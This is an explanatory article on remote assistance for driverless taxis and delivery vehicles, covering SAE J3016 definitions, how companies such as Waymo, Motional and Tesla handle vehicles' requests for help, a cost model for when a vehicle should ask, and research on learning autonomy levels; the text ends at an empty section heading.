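# Remote assistance for driverless taxis and delivery vehicles

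## What remote assistance is and who uses it

Remote assistance is help that a person in a distant operations centre gives to a driverless vehicle while the vehicle continues to drive itself. Companies that run driverless taxis and delivery vehicles use it for situations that their software cannot resolve alone. Roadworks are a common case. In one example, construction equipment blocks a lane, and the road crew has sprayed temporary lines leading traffic onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. The software on board detects the unusual markings and sends camera images and other sensor data to the operations centre, with a request to confirm whether the vehicle can follow the new lines. A remote assistant checks the images and approves, and the vehicle follows the lines around the equipment. Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium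 (AVSC), an industry group that writes guidelines for driverless vehicles, gave this example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*.

In this exchange, the human gave permission and the machine drove. Much of the dispute about driverless fleets is over whether that description holds in practice. Most of the vocabulary for that dispute comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes voluntary technical standards, wrote this edition with the International Organization for Standardization.

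### The driving task and Level 4

J3016 starts from the "dynamic driving task", which covers everything that someone must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, recognising and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) reproduces the AVSC's rough time scales for the layers of driving. Operational functions, such as a steering correction, take milliseconds, and tactical ones, such as choosing a lane or overtaking, take seconds. The strategic layer above them is trip planning, such as choosing a destination or departure time, which J3016 leaves outside the driving task.

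An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Its makers design it for particular conditions, such as a mapped district of a city in fair weather and at certain hours. The J3016 standard calls these conditions the operational design domain, and it ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system drives within its operational design domain with no expectation that anyone will need to intervene. At Level 5, it would drive without the limits of an operational design domain.

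Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself if a sensor fails or the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or it may stop in its lane, so a taxi that blocks a street can still meet the definition.

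Under the standard, a Level 4 vehicle can be safe without a remote assistant, but it needs one to get moving again without a long wait for somebody to drive out to it. However, the manufacturer decides which level to claim, and SAE International concedes that the information behind the classification "cannot be empirically derived". The level describes what the manufacturer intends the vehicle to do, which observers cannot determine from its behaviour.

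### Assistance, driving and monitoring

Section 3.23 of J3016 defines remote assistance as event-driven help from a human elsewhere. When the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, the human gives the driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip. The ADS performs the complete driving task throughout. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In another, the assistant provides a new path around unannounced roadworks.

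Section 3.24 of J3016 defines remote driving as performing part or all of the driving task in real time from a distance. The remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates, and has the authority to overrule the automated driving system (ADS). Many people call this teleoperation, but J3016 avoids the word because its meaning varies in the literature.

In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the J3016 standard, described a driverless vehicle blocked by a double-parked one, where the only way past is across a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. If someone in the operations centre steers the driverless vehicle round with a joystick, that is remote driving, and Wendling would class the vehicle as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the pass on its own, that is remote assistance,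 and the vehicle is Level 4. In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) are stricter about the first case and place the system at Level 1 or 2 while remote driving lasts. They disagree with Wendling less than it seems, because she classifies the design of the vehicle and they classify what happens at a given moment of the trip. J3016 allows a remote driver to bring a Level 4 delivery vehicle back to its yard after it has had a failure and parked itself. A vehicle seems to lose its level when it depends on a remote driver to handle situations or failures that it should handle alone.

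Continuous monitoring is a separate activity, which the AVSC defines as continual oversight of a vehicle's operation from beyond line of sight. J3016 notes that a person who notices a telephone ringing was not necessarily monitoring it. Similarly, a remote assistant, in the pure form of the role, responds to requests without monitoring the vehicle. Waymo, the largest American operator, describes its own staff this way in *Advice, not control* (2026). They do not continuously watch a vehicle or a set of vehicles, and the ADS can use or reject the advice they give in response to specific requests. The British national standards body, BSI (2023), draws the line between watching and driving differently. It counts as a remote driver anyone who monitors the road from afar "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", which includes a person who watches a video feed with a finger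 on a stop button.

The AVSC built on J3016 with a guideline, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), partly to clear up the confusion between assistance and driving. The guideline keeps the J3016 definition and adds the term "trigger" for an event or threshold, set in advance by the developer, that prompts the vehicle to request help. It also lists things an assistant might do, from confirming a planned manoeuvre to temporarily changing a driving rule. A second guideline, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), came out that August and covers the training and assessment of assistants.

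These definitions don't clearly separate assistance from driving. Recognising and classifying objects is part of the driving task, and at Level 4 the ADS is supposed to perform all of that task. Yet the assistant who identifies the empty bag has classified an object. Bogdoll and colleagues noticed that, read strictly, the standard lets an assistant work out what the object is but not pass the answer to the vehicle. They found it unclear where to put such systems and placed them under Levels 4 and 5 anyway. Proposing a path raises the same difficulty, because manoeuvre planning is also a driving subtask. The best defence of the definition is that the ADS treats human input as one more piece of information, checks it against its own sensors and can reject it. The distinction between advising and driving then depends on how readily the vehicle rejects bad advice, and outsiders cannot inspect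 the software that determines this.

A remote assistant's wrong answer can affect safety even when the assistant is not driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo vehicle that stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026 and asked whether the bus had its signals on. An assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Under J3016, the ADS performed the driving task throughout. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, told AutoVision News that the AVSC guideline gives the vehicle all responsibility for safety-critical functions and remote assistance none.

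### Why the distinction matters

SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal, but lawmakers have made a similar distinction between assisting a vehicle and driving it. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles, which the French Ministry for Transportation summarises, lets a "remote intervention operator" carry out certain tasks from outside the vehicle but forbids this person to drive it. The ADS must keep performing the driving task. A company whose remote staff steer its cars in traffic, even rarely, therefore falls outside this definition. A United Nations working group on rules for automated driving has considered a similar interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which remote intervention would cover support for tactical functions while the ADS performs the entire driving task.

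Definitions of remote assistance do not fully agree. French law counts an instruction to change the route or the stopping points as remote intervention, whereas J3016 excludes the choice of destinations from remote assistance. BSI's definition includes giving information to passengers and other road users, which the American definition leaves out. Companies in different countries may therefore mean somewhat different work when they report on "remote assistance".

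Remote assistance takes less labour than remote driving. A remote driver can handle only one vehicle at a time, while an assistant is busy only while answering a request and can then serve another vehicle. A fleet that needs only assistance can therefore grow much faster than its staff. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. Koopman sees frequent requests as a concern for economies of scale rather than for safety. He argues that the dangerous vehicle is the one that should call for help but instead "is driving confused without realizing it". A low number of requests could therefore mean either that vehicles rarely need help or that they fail to notice when they do.

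### The other people behind a driverless fleet

Remote assistants are one of several groups that do the work of running a driverless fleet, which J3016 calls fleet operations. J3016 defines dispatch as placing a vehicle in service by switching on the ADS, but in ordinary usage the word also means sending the vehicle to a pick-up point. The AVSC separates this kind of work with vehicles from work with people, such as helping a passenger who left his keys on the seat, talking with police and fire crews, or helping a motorist whose way is blocked by a parked robotaxi. One employee may hold several of these roles, which makes it harder to count remote assistants.

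Waymo called its service "fleet response" in *Fleet response* (2024) and now mostly calls it remote assistance. The service includes a US-based Event Response Team, which mainly handles events in the field such as collisions, towing and encounters with police, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The AVSC's scheme does not count talking to the police as remote assistance, but Waymo includes the team in its figure of 70. Axios describes one encounter in which a police officer climbed into a Waymo vehicle, switched off the ADS with the company's help and drove the vehicle into a parking garage. Waymo says this took less than three minutes.

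Passengers deal with staff other than the remote assistants. Waymo explains on a help page for riders that if a car stops and cannot continue, a support employee calls the passenger through the car's speakers and sends Roadside Assistance, a field team in yellow safety vests. A member of that team unlocks the car and drives it for the rest of the trip. Waymo also says on this page that it monitors all of its active cars, which seems to conflict with its statement that its remote assistants do no continuous monitoring. Both can be true if software or another team does the monitoring, but Waymo does not specify in either place who or what does it.

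### Who runs driverless services

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest fleet in the United States and carries passengers with no employee on board. It reached 13 metropolitan areas when it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026. Waymo does not publish exact fleet figures by city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relayed Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and smaller numbers elsewhere. The estimates for the ten largest areas add up to at least 3,600, close to the total of roughly 4,000 that Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, took from an October Semafor report. According to that report, Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

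Tesla's fleet is harder to judge. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) counted 1,302 Tesla vehicles in the Texas state register on 11 November 2026, up from 739 a month earlier, compared with 1,297 for Waymo. Of the Teslas, 573 were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The register lists vehicles that a company may operate without a driver in Texas, but not how many are in service or whether a safety employee rides along. The number in service may be much lower than the number registered. Bloomberg's September estimates of Waymo's fleets in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio total around 500 vehicles, well under half the number Waymo had registered ten weeks later, though some of that difference may be growth.

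Tesla also departs from the usual division of labour. In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven companies about their remote staff, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out the replies. All seven use remote assistants. Nearly all insisted that their assistants do not drive, but Tesla stated that its staff can take control of a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. J3016 defines that as remote driving, whatever the job title. Whether it affects the level of Tesla's cars would depend on whether staff use it to move a car that has already brought itself to a safe stop or to get a car through traffic that it cannot handle.

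The other companies on Markey's list are at different stages, and his report gives no fleet sizes for them. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in a purpose-built vehicle without a steering wheel and calls its remote assistants "tacticians". Motional typically still has a supervisor in the car, so a slow or mistaken answer from its operations centre matters less. May Mobility runs shuttles and robotaxis, some with an operator on board and some without. Nuro began with small delivery vehicles and now also supplies its driving system for robotaxis, and Aurora automates lorries. Outside the United States, the main operators are three Chinese companies, Baidu (under the name Apollo Go), Pony.ai and WeRide, all of which run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. WeRide also runs them in Abu Dhabi.

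General Motors ended its Cruise robotaxi business, once Waymo's closest rival in San Francisco, in December 2024. A little over a year earlier, Cruise had given figures for how often its cars sent requests for help.

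## When a vehicle asks for help, and how that changes

A figure like Cruise's counts requests, so interpreting it requires knowing what makes a vehicle send one. Engineers decide part of this in advance, such as which lane markings the vehicle may cross without approval. The rest depends on how well the ADS handles the roads it drives on. Together these set the autonomy boundary, which separates situations where the vehicle acts alone from those where it asks first. Companies mostly describe this boundary through examples. None of the seven that wrote to Senator Markey in early 2026 included a full list of when its vehicles ask for help.

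### What prompts a request

Many requests begin with a scene that the ADS can detect but cannot interpret with confidence. In Waymo's example, a vehicle approaches a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones and asks which lane they close. Aurora describes a vehicle that stops at a junction where a guard is directing traffic. After a while, the system notifies an assistant that the vehicle has stopped mid-route. The assistant sees the guard sending traffic down another street and tells the vehicle to go that way. Aurora's vehicle only has to register that it has stood still for too long, whereas Waymo's has to recognise that the cones are ambiguous and form a specific question about them. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as another situation in which Aurora's lorries might need human judgement.

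Obinna Asinugo, the product manager who leads Motional's remote assistance, says in the company's *Smart Choices* that its cars mostly stop because they have found several ways forward and cannot select one. He says a blocked sensor can also make a car stop.

In other requests, the vehicle may understand the scene but need permission to act. May Mobility wrote in its letter to Markey that its assistants suggest or approve choices that may take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Waymo's vehicles do not normally cross private driveways, but the company shows an assistant guiding a vehicle across one to make more room for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. Motional programs its cars not to cross a lane divider, so a car asks for help when it can only proceed by crossing one. Motional also claims that the car will refuse any suggestion that breaks driving rules, such as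 mounting a kerb, which is not quite consistent with asking for help to cross a divider. Presumably assistants can approve exceptions to some rules but not others, but Motional does not explain which.

When another vehicle blocks an intersection, a Motional car contacts an assistant once it becomes clear that the other vehicle is not going to move. A car should wait long enough that assistants don't spend time on traffic jams that would have cleared by themselves, but not so long that it becomes an obstruction. Motional also describes an algorithm that could rank the waiting requests. It would give high priority to crashes and scenes with emergency vehicles, and would consider whether the car has a passenger and how long it has been stuck.

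After a suspected collision, a Waymo vehicle sends an alert and asks a person to confirm what happened. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the alert should arrive in about 100 milliseconds, but the vehicle should pull over with or without the confirmation. Some requests have nothing to do with driving. Waymo's assistants also check whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning, and Tesla's assistants speak over two-way audio with riders who ask for help. Outsiders can therefore learn little about how well the cars drive from a total that includes these requests.

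Nearly all of these requests start with the vehicle, which has to detect that something is wrong. Axios, reporting on a Waymo vehicle at the scene of a shooting, pointed to the limits of such systems when vehicles or the public need urgent intervention. Someone in the street who needs a driverless car to move at once must either depend on the automated driving system to notice or find another way to reach the company.

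### Asking before help is necessary

Under SAE International's 2023 guideline, a vehicle asks for help in circumstances its automated driving system was not designed to handle, where it should also bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Motional's cars similarly make a safe stop or a comparable manoeuvre before asking for help. Motional told Markey in a letter that most of these exchanges happen at a standstill or at very low speed.

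Waymo's vehicles also ask for help earlier. Waymo told Markey in its letter that the ADS contacts an assistant in ambiguous situations where more context may help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", which it calls a safety redundancy. The vehicle keeps driving and collecting sensor data while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says the ADS resolves "a vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. For instance, a vehicle might ask about cones it sees from a distance, find as it gets closer that its lane is open, and drive on before anyone replies.

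Waymo uses this to argue that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its ADS performs. That is reasonable, since a vehicle that asks early and often may depend on people less than one that asks only when it is stuck. But the argument does not extend to requests that a human answered before the vehicle had resolved the matter itself. Those are much better evidence of dependence, and answers that changed the vehicle's plan are better still. Markey had asked what share of sessions changed the driving plan, but Waymo treated that figure as confidential too, and it has not put a number on "vast majority".

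Early requests add to the same workload as urgent ones, even when the vehicle could do without the answer. Confirmation checks caused trouble this way during a blackout in San Francisco.

### When a question is worth its cost

A simple decision rule shows why a vehicle might ask about something that it would probably get right. Let p be the chance that the vehicle's own choice is wrong, and h the chance that the choice is still wrong after a human has answered. Let L be the loss from a wrong choice and c the cost of asking, both in the same units. If the vehicle acts alone, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the expected loss is hL, plus the cost c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

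(p − h)L > c.

The left side is the average loss that the human's answer prevents. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any operator.

| Situation | p | h | L | c | (p − h)L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1000 | 5 | 15 | Ask |
| The vehicle chooses better | 0.008 | 0.005 | 1000 | 5 | 3 | Do not ask |
| Asking costs more | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1000 | 20 | 15 | Do not ask |

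Equivalently, the vehicle should ask when p is greater than h + c/L. This threshold is 0.01 at the starting point and 0.025 when the cost of asking is 20. If the cost drops to 1, the threshold falls to 0.006, and a vehicle with a 99.3% chance of being right should still ask. This is one possible explanation for Waymo's early requests, because the cost of asking is low if the vehicle keeps moving and can withdraw the question when it finds the answer itself.

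In the table, requests stop either because the vehicle has improved or because the company has run short of assistants or decided that they are too expensive. An outsider who sees only the number of requests cannot tell which. Wrong choices become more common in both cases, rising from 0.5% with human help to 0.8% for the improved vehicle acting alone and 2% for the unimproved one. Under the rule, the vehicle still does not ask, because the extra errors cost less than the requests would. A vehicle makes fewer mistakes by not asking only when p falls below h.

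Whether a vehicle asks for help depends heavily on which losses the company counts. The company pays the assistants, but other road users bear part of the loss from a bad manoeuvre. If the company counts only 200 of the 1000 units of loss at the starting point, it values the benefit of asking at 3 rather than 15. That is less than the cost of 5, so the vehicle drives on without asking. The cost of asking includes delays as well as wages. A vehicle waiting for an answer can hold up its passenger and the traffic behind it, and its request can delay the response to another vehicle.

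The rule also needs a good estimate of p, which the ADS has to produce itself. If the true chance of error is 0.02 but the system estimates it at 0.002, it won't ask for help under any of the thresholds above. This is the failure Koopman describes, in which a confused vehicle keeps driving without detecting its own confusion. The value of h is also uncertain because it varies with the question and the person answering, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed. The rule doesn't apply to decisions that can't wait the seconds an answer takes, such as an emergency stop. Waymo states that its requests are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

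Koopman (2025) writes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a company that reduces human involvement enough may become profitable, but one that reduces it too far, or in the wrong way, may go out of business after a high-profile crash. He expects people to remain necessary well beyond this decade because machine learning is vulnerable to rare events with serious consequences. Kyle Vogt, who ran Cruise, saw little value in reducing its cars' requests for help much further. Motional suggests that the remaining cases may not be worth the effort of eliminating, and compares them to the last drops of juice in an orange. A car might come across a mattress that has fallen off a lorry and blocked a lane once a year, for example, which is too seldom to supply much training data.

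### A model that learns where its boundary should be

The decision rule takes its quantities as given, but a machine could also learn some of them from the people who help it. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, worked out a way to do this. A competence-aware system estimates how well it would do at each of several levels of autonomy and chooses the level accordingly. Their main example has four levels:

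- At level 0, a person carries out the action manually.
- At level 1, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval.
- At level 2, the machine acts while a person watches and can override it.
- At level 3, the machine acts with nobody involved.

These levels are separate from the SAE levels of driving automation. They apply to a single action in a single situation, so a vehicle might follow a lane at level 3 but need level 1 to pass a parked lorry.

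The system uses three kinds of information. It has a model of its surroundings, with the likely results of each action and the penalty attached to it. It has an "autonomy profile", which lists the levels of autonomy allowed for each action in each situation. It also has estimates of how often people will approve, refuse or override an action, and how much effort each response takes. It uses all three to choose an action and a level at every step, so that it reaches its goal with the lowest total penalty. The plan may never use a level that the profile forbids. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) keeps this condition in its own definition of such a system.

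A vehicle at level 1 asks a person for approval before it tries to pass an obstacle. If the person refuses, the vehicle stays where it is and the request is wasted. After each response, the system updates its estimate of how likely approval is in that situation. If requests are repeatedly refused, it starts to favour another route or a handover to a person, because asking again would probably be wasted. Repeated approvals make asking seem unnecessary, so the system starts to favour a higher level. But before it tries a level that its profile forbids, it must ask a person to change the profile, a step that Basich and colleagues call "gated exploration".

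In one simulated experiment, a delivery robot had to cross a campus with crosswalks and doors, only some of which it could open. In the first episode, the robot sought approval for 45.8% of its actions. By the 150th, it sought approval for none, handling 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and still leaving the other 12.5% to a person. It needed about 275 human responses to reach that point.

In another experiment, a car had to pass an obstacle on a single-lane road by moving into the oncoming lane. At first it could do so only with approval or under manual control. Once in the oncoming lane, it could no longer stop safely and wait for a reply, so the profile allowed only manual control or supervision by someone ready to override. The car learned to make the whole pass unsupervised. After fewer than 60 human responses, it was choosing the best level in almost 90% of situations. It had rarely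 or never encountered the rest.

That gap matters more on a real road than in a simulation. The proof that the system will find its best level assumes that it meets every situation often enough to learn from it and that the person answers consistently. Rare and dangerous situations are the least likely to occur often enough. The system may also lack the concepts to make sense of correct answers. Basich and colleagues imagine a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them, and cannot tell the two kinds apart. If a person correctly approves only the push doors, the answers will seem random to the robot. It will still settle on a level, but possibly a low one.

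In this model, "competence" describes the machine and the person together. If the person underrates the machine, it will keep asking longer than it needs to. The same logic implies a worse problem if the person approves too readily, because the machine can learn that it no longer needs approval.

Level 2 is also mostly unavailable to driverless fleets without an employee on board, because a remote assistant who does not monitor the vehicle cannot override it halfway through a manoeuvre. A fleet vehicle either gets approval before it crosses into the oncoming lane or decides alone, and then has to complete or abandon the manoeuvre by itself. Level 0 usually means sending somebody out to the car, except at Tesla, whose staff can drive one slowly from a distance.

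### What moves the boundary in working fleets

As a fleet learns from experience, its vehicles may drive better or judge their own chances of error better, or the company may change how sure they must be before they act alone. The clearest public evidence concerns the driving. Motional describes how it can use the paths that its remote assistants draw for stuck cars. When a car follows one of these paths, the company has a record of the path and of everything the car's sensors detected along the way, including how far the path stayed from other road users. It can use this record to train a neural network to generate paths, with no further labelling by people. If the path fails, the company can use the record to teach the car what not to do. The next time a car gets stuck in a similar place, the network can suggest a path, and the assistant only has to review and approve it.

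Motional also describes testing new driving models with its remote assistants before loading them into the cars. The model suggests a solution, and the assistant judges whether it is good. In its 2026 letter to Markey, the company confirmed that human-reviewed paths can become training data and that it aims to reduce the need for assistance.

Motional's system learns from human help, but it falls short of the competence-aware model. A network that proposes better paths reduces the assistant's work on each request, but it may not reduce the number of requests, because an assistant still has to approve the path. What the car can do on its own changes only when it is allowed to take such a path without asking, and Motional does not explain who makes that decision or on what evidence.

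The training data also have limits. Motional is confident that a human-drawn path worked because a car has driven it, but one successful trip shows only that the path was passable that time, since even a path that fails once in a hundred trips will usually succeed on the first. The records also come only from situations in which the car stopped or asked for help. When a car makes a mistake without detecting a problem, there is no assistance session to learn from, so the company has to find those errors by other means, such as crash reports and reviews of ordinary driving.

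Other parts of the boundary look like rules that people write. May Mobility's "pre-approved" behaviour implies that someone drew up a list, and Motional's ban on crossing lane dividers is a similar rule. At Waymo, changes seem to reach the vehicles through tested software releases. In its letter to Markey, the company said it checks in every release cycle that the ADS refuses unsafe path suggestions as intended. Nothing in the letter suggests that a Waymo vehicle loosens its own limits on the road. A safety engineer would probably see this as a strength, since people can test a release before it goes out. It also lets the company change the boundary overnight across a whole fleet.

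Patent filings show other methods companies have considered, though a filing doesn't prove that a method is in use. Patsnap's *Patent Drafting Analysis of Zoox's Machine-Learning AV Teleoperation Optimization System*, a vendor's summary of a patent granted in July 2021, describes a vehicle that calculates a confidence level and then sends a request to a teleoperator. This is similar to the decision rule above, with the confidence level used in place of p.

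In November 2024, Aurora applied for a patent on spreading one vehicle's request for help through a fleet. Prosecution Insights' *Remote Live Map System for Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces the patent office's first review of the application. After an assistance session with one vehicle, the system would attach a trigger to that location and send it to other vehicles. When one of them came within a set distance or crossed a virtual boundary, the trigger could suggest a new session, an action or a path to follow. A single human answer could then change when every lorry on the route asks for help, within minutes and without retraining. A wrong answer could spread just as quickly unless each vehicle checked the suggestion for itself. The examiner rejected 18 of the 20 claims as abstract ideas in a non-final decision.

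A Waymo patent application from December 2023 proposes that a model, rather than a person, answer a vehicle's request for help. Prosecution Insights' *Methods and Systems for using a Visual Language Model* explains that the vehicle would detect an unexpected problem, form a question about it and send the question with some of its sensor data to a remote computer. A model trained on both images and text would answer, and the vehicle would use the reply to plan its next move. The examiner rejected the claims at first review, partly by comparing them with an earlier patent that uses the abbreviation "VLM". In that patent, the letters stand for "vehicle lifecycle manager", a component that controls the vehicle's power, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether Waymo's idea was new. If a company adopted this method, the cost of each request could fall sharply, and its vehicles might ask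 for help more often while people answered fewer of the requests. A count of human answers would then miss part of the vehicles' dependence on outside help.

### What the reported trends can show

Of the seven companies, only Motional gave figures in its letter for how its requests have changed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car past an unusual static obstacle. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles.

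These percentages describe the mix of interactions but don't measure how often they happen. The published figures are consistent with Motional's cars needing help as often as before, or almost 90% less often. Suppose the cars had 100 remote interactions over a certain distance in 2022, of which 90 concerned static obstacles. If they still have 100 over the same distance, then 6 concern static obstacles and 94 concern something else. If the other kinds have instead stayed at 10, the total has dropped to about 11.

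The figures suggest that static-obstacle interactions became rarer per mile, since otherwise interactions of all kinds would have had to grow about fifteenfold per mile, which seems unlikely. Motional's explanation is also plausible, because a car that can change lanes around a parked van doesn't need remote help to pass it. But the cars may have driven on different streets in 2026 than in 2022, and the letter gives no mileage for either year.

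Waymo told Markey in its letter that improvements to the ADS have "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile, and that it expects this to continue. Motional's percentages cannot support that claim, and Waymo gives no figure for its own fleet. Two years earlier, Waymo had written that its system "needs less help" as it improves. This may well be true, since a fleet that drives over four million miles a week meets the same kinds of roadworks and double-parked vans repeatedly, and its engineers have every reason to work on the most common ones. But requests per mile would also fall if the fleet added easier miles, if Waymo made its vehicles wait longer before asking, or if it dropped some of the early confirmation checks. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need the rate for similar roads over time, the share of requests that people answered, and some measure of the errors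 made without help.

Waymo has at least part of this information. It wrote that it keeps detailed internal records of request frequency by city and time of day, which it uses to plan staffing and regards as trade secrets. May Mobility declined to give its rate because companies do not measure it in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. That is a reasonable objection to comparing companies, but a weaker one to publishing a single company's trend under a fixed definition. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and Tesla did not address Markey's question about it in its letter. Nuro and Zoox gave no rate either.

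The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a manufacturer's description of the ADS to include the conditions that trigger a request to a remote operator, according to DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility. An authority that holds this description can at least compare the stated conditions with what the vehicles do, even if the public never sees it.

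## What happens during a request

When a vehicle asks for help, it sends a question to the operations centre with live views of its surroundings. Software passes the request to a suitable assistant, who studies the scene and replies. The ADS compares the reply with what its sensors detect at that moment and follows it, delays it or rejects it. In its letter to Markey, Waymo puts the average time between request and reply at "a matter of seconds". Its vehicles often settle the question themselves before the reply arrives.

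### From the question to the answer

An assistant at Waymo sees live video from the vehicle's exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional picture of what the vehicle has detected. The assistant can also rewind the video, which helps because they usually weren't watching the vehicle just before the request. Earlier footage can show, for example, whether a stopped lorry has just parked or is waiting to turn. Zoox's tacticians can hear what the vehicle's microphones pick up and see its planned next move. Motional gives its assistants the exterior views but no access to cameras or microphones in the cabin.

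Assistants do not choose which vehicle to help. At Waymo, software matches each request with a free assistant certified for that type of request, and an assistant's account opens only the tools their certificates cover. After replying, the assistant returns to a general pool. Tesla's assistants watch a queue of requests but cannot connect to a car until software assigns it to them.

In the simplest case, the assistant answers a question, such as which lane a row of cones closes. The answer affects the vehicle's path only indirectly, because the ADS still plans the way past the closed lane. A Waymo assistant can also ask the vehicle to use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path.

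At Motional, the car sends a proposed plan with its request. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a crowded pick-up area where the car would otherwise wait. This is quicker than drawing a path from scratch, but it means the assistant starts from the car's plan.

### Choosing among paths that the vehicle offers

*Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) describes a form of remote assistance in which the vehicle offers several paths and a human operator picks one. The aim was to relieve operators of drawing paths. In earlier experiments, operators who drew paths worked under heavy pressure, and the vehicles kept stopping and starting.

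Their vehicle asks for help when it cannot continue without leaving its operational design domain, for example because something blocks its lane. It marks the obstacle on its map and temporarily opens up areas and manoeuvres that it normally avoids. In order of preference, these are bus lanes, parking areas, pavements, unpaved ground and crossing a solid line. It then searches the enlarged map for routes, and gives each step from one map segment, i, to the next, j, a cost:

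c(i, j) = w₁d(i, j) + w₂/p(i)

Here d is the distance, p is the preference for the kind of ground or exception involved, and w₁ and w₂ set how much each part counts. Suppose that w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 100. A 60-metre detour over a parking area with a preference of 4 costs 60 + 25 = 85, while a 40-metre detour over a pavement with a preference of 2 costs 40 + 50 = 90. The vehicle would recommend the parking area even though the detour is longer. (These numbers are illustrative.)

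The formula penalizes a segment less if it needs two exceptions rather than one, because it adds their preferences and a larger p lowers the penalty. If the parking-area detour also crossed a solid line with a preference of 1, its cost would fall from 85 to 80. Presumably Majstorović and Diermeyer intended the opposite, and a working system would need to correct this.

A second planner turns the best routes into paths that a car can physically steer, including tight manoeuvres. The assistant usually sees no more than three paths, because a longer list could be overwhelming. The screen highlights the top-ranked path and uses icons to show which exceptions each path requires. The assistant chooses a path and takes responsibility for the legality of its exceptions. The vehicle remains responsible for driving and safety, and can stop and request help again at any point.

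Majstorović and Diermeyer expect this to shorten interactions and reduce stress, but they tested the software only in simulation, on fairly simple scenes, and had not yet run a study with human assistants. The method also depends on the planner. If the planner finds no path, it returns an error and the assistant has nothing to choose from, even though a person might have spotted a way through.

### What the vehicle does with the answer

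A video in Waymo's May 2024 explainer shows a vehicle checking a human assistant's advice before acting on it. The assistant suggests a path, but the vehicle has detected a cyclist about to enter that path, so it waits. Once the road is clear, it follows the suggestion and backs up to make space. The assistant then proposes that it merge back onto the road, and the vehicle does so.

May Mobility's vehicles can likewise reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and the company's software blocks expired commands. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the tactician had been looking at old images. These safeguards work best for advice about where to drive, because the vehicle can compare a path with the objects around it. They are weaker when the advice supplies a fact the vehicle could not establish itself, as when the assistant in Austin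 wrongly reported that a school bus had no signals on.

The vehicle may stop despite the assistant's input if it determines that stopping is safest. Waymo says the vehicle can sometimes resume driving by itself, without a visit from the roadside team.

All the companies that described their records to Markey keep some log of these sessions, but they record different things. May Mobility writes each proposal into the vehicle's log and records assistants' screens throughout their shifts, but does not keep the raw data stream after a session. The screen recording can show investigators what the assistant saw before answering. According to Interiano, Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the assistance software. A request that the lorry resolved before then might therefore leave no session recording, though the lorry may keep its own record. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits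 a selection of sessions each week.

Waymo also reports that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited its programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of its centres and examined whether the work there counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC guideline. The audit is useful outside evidence on how the work is organised, but Waymo's letter includes no audit findings on how often assistants give wrong answers.

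### Waiting for an answer

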